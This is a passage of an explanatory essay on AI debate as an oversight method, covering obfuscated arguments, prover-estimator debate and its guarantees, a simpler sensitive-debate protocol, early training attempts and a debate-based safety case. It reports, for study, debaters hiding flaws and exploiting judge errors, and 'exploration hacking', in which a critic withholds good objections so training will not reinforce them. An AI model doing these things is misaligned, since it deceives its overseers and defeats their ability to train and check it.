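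Hard questions favour obfuscation. The proposer finds the right answer less often, so honesty earns less reward, and the critic has more trouble locating flaws, so false arguments earn more. Kenton and colleagues expect a further problem in subjects without clear answers, where a judge may find it much harder than in mathematics to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible reasoning. Debate training is meant for questions with these features, so its success on competition problems may be weak evidence of whether it would favour honesty or obfuscation on those questions.

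A proof that honesty can win doesn't guarantee that training will find the honest strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who never see the right answers and have to learn from the judge's verdicts how it decides. In one example, a proposer repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question and can back its answer with either of two arguments. One argument leads the judge to the truth whatever the critic says, but if the proposer uses the other, the judge agrees with the critic.

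Suppose the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, and the critic concedes. The proposer wins, has no reason to change, and keeps giving the wrong answer forever. If the proposer chooses its first answer and argument at random, this happens a quarter of the time. If the critic always disputes the answer, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the right answer. A patch that discourages critics from objecting, such as a large penalty for spurious objections, could therefore preserve a false argument that the proposer would have abandoned if the critic had objected more often.

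Lechner and colleagues also construct a case in which opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. They suggest developers look into cooperative training. But their cooperating debaters already share the aim of giving correct answers, which is what debate training is supposed to produce.

Their results on judge errors are more worrying for a developer who has closed most exploits but not all. In ordinary online learning, a few wrong labels add a roughly similar number of mistakes. In debate, if the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. This worst case assumes the errors fall where they do the most harm, but they won't fall at random if a debater has learned to look for them.

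### How prover-estimator debate tries to make obfuscation unprofitable

The most direct solution is to change the rules so that an argument with an unfindable flaw earns little. Prover-estimator debate does this by making the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a simplified account of the protocol. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revised version that fixes an error in the original main theorem. It works as follows:

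1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim under debate into a few sub-claims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for that claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. These new estimates imply a probability for the claim under debate. If that probability differs from the estimator's earlier one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same rule.
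5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the two repeat the process on it.
6. At the last level, the claim is small enough for the judge to decide directly, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the verdict.

The prover gains whatever the estimator loses. The possible rewards grow at each level, so an estimator that lies early can't profit by switching to the truth later. When it switches, its new estimates contradict its old ones, and an honest prover that predicted the direction of the change gains more than it had lost until then.

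In earlier recursive debates, the critic had to choose which branch to attack and lost if it missed the flaw. Here the prover chooses the branch and has to show where the estimator is wrong. Suppose the prover defends "safe to merge" with four sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can rate the code as almost certainly unsafe and still give each sub-claim a 75% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because one false sub-claim is enough to make the code unsafe.

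The prover now picks a sub-claim at random and says that 75% is too low. If the judge rules on that sub-claim next, the prover gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, so its average gain is zero. The hidden flaw still protects the prover from direct refutation, but the prover no longer gains from it.

### Stability and the two guarantees

An honest prover must also be able to win, which requires its argument to be stable, meaning roughly that a small chance of error in each sub-claim doesn't become a large chance of error in the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. The error in the 2025 theorem came from defining stability with probabilities that depended on the earlier sub-claims. The revised definition uses each sub-claim's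 overall probability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random quarter of the favorable studies are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead requires all of 100 sub-claims to be true, a 1% chance of error in each can be enough to make it false, and ρ is 100.

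The theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward whatever the estimator does. Soundness means that a suitable estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward below that level. For a debate with d levels of sub-claims, they are

honest prover's expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any prover's expected reward ≤ (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. The first guarantee requires the prover to have a stable argument and to know the right answer to every sub-claim. The second doesn't require stability, so a prover can't escape it by making a delicate or obfuscated argument.

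In the toy model's terms, this patch lowers the return on obfuscation below that on a stable honest argument. It would also let the developer check training without an answer key, because a prover that is often wrong can't earn as much reward as the honest prover against a good enough estimator. But a prover might also earn a high reward because the estimator is weak, so the developer would first have to know that the estimator was playing well.

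The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that anyone can train one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator with a procedure that no one can run, because each step requires knowing the right answers. The limit on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. That factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

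The difference in rewards can also be so small that training could easily miss it, even though honesty gets the highest reward. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/256, or about 0.004, and a prover that is right half the time can get about half of that. Rewards in the last round, by comparison, can be as large as 1.

The theory also assumes that the two debaters know much the same things. When a reader asked what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator didn't, Irving replied that the protocol needs some guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows. That guarantee could fail against a much stronger prover.

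### Why Barnes wasn't persuaded

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. The protocol doesn't solve the examples that first illustrated the problem. In Barnes's view, the difficulty was always in rejecting obfuscated arguments without also rejecting honest ones that look the same.

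Irving agreed with this assessment, and the original post had already said that the work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But independence is hard to judge. A proposer might offer twenty passing tests as evidence that its code is safe, even though the same misunderstanding of the task shaped all twenty.

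Barnes sees two ways the problem could still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might rarely come up, either because they are hard to build or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the human experiments may have missed such arguments by relying too little on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone might design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would recognize which branch contained a flaw if there were one. A judge could then trust some long, delicate arguments, which isn't possible in prover-estimator debate.

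### A simpler protocol with the same limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with simpler rules. The proposer breaks its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic can then either show that the argument is too sensitive and win, or pick a sub-claim at random for the next round. The critic calculates the probabilities for this choice from the structure of the argument and never has to know which sub-claim is false.

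In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If the claim is false but the proposer says that two thirds of the papers support it, at least a quarter of the papers it cites must not, so a random check exposes a false sub-claim at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one wrongly counted paper could overturn the result, and the critic wins by pointing this out.

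Over d levels, the critic catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates on the same answer give a 95% chance of catching it. With 99 papers or other sub-claims at each level, a complete search would check about 970,000 final claims. Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's. They expect training to be more stable as a result, but they haven't trained any debaters.

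Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't help with the formal-logic argument that Barnes and Christiano devised. Each claim in that argument depends on two others that must both be true, so ρ is 2, and over ten levels the critic has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false leaf, no better than picking a leaf at random. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if it can only ask human judges questions and see their answers. The proof makes precise the trade-off between size and robustness that Barnes and Christiano had described.

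The protocol also depends on the judge being right about the final claims. Honest proposers always win a single three-level debate, but liars may win as often as 63 times in 64, a difference of less than two percentage points. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, an honest proposer will lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. Developers would therefore have to close the easy exploits very thoroughly before these rules could separate honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

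### What it would take to train honest debaters

Guan and Hou were the first to report training language models on prover-estimator debate. They tried Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and all three learned almost nothing.

Guan and Hou attribute the lack of learning to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way gradient-based training works, not merely to scale. Their experiment can't distinguish the effect of the mismatch from that of scale. The 8-billion-parameter run needed 200 gigabytes of memory and took four days for 120 rounds. They also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely reasons. The tiny reward differences in the theorem make a mismatch plausible, but so few updates would probably have taught these models little under any rules.

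They propose testing for obfuscation only after the basic training works. They would first make the verdicts on final claims more reliable, then train the estimator separately until its probabilities are accurate, then train the prover and estimator together, and finally test the models on deep arguments with hidden flaws. This order makes sense because a prover does not need to hide a flaw from an estimator that outputs about 50% for everything.

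Under the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a developer would have to show that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters at equilibrium, when each is responding as well as possible to the other. This must also hold for debaters with realistic computing power. In the version based on prover-estimator debate, the estimator may need more computation than the prover, but only by a polynomial factor. The developer would also have to show that such training reaches that equilibrium, at least approximately.

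The theorems mostly address the first two requirements. For the third, a developer could show that further training brings little improvement and that the answers look reasonable. That would suggest the debaters had reached a local equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behavior slightly, but a very different strategy might still do much better. Buhl and colleagues also worry that a model may have learned something from experience that it could defend step by step only with an enormous argument, which would make the honest equilibrium slow to find.

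They think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never raise a good objection, so that people don't learn about it. They propose checking for this by freezing the proposer and training the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the debaters weren't avoiding better strategies. They say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this reliably, and that such guarantees are much more useful when the reward is accurate. If the judge is easy to fool, more thorough exploration would also find more ways to fool it.

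Both debaters stopped improving in the Gemini runs, possibly because they had reached the best strategies available under those rules. But a developer would see the same plateau if the critic kept quibbling because it had never tried a better strategy.
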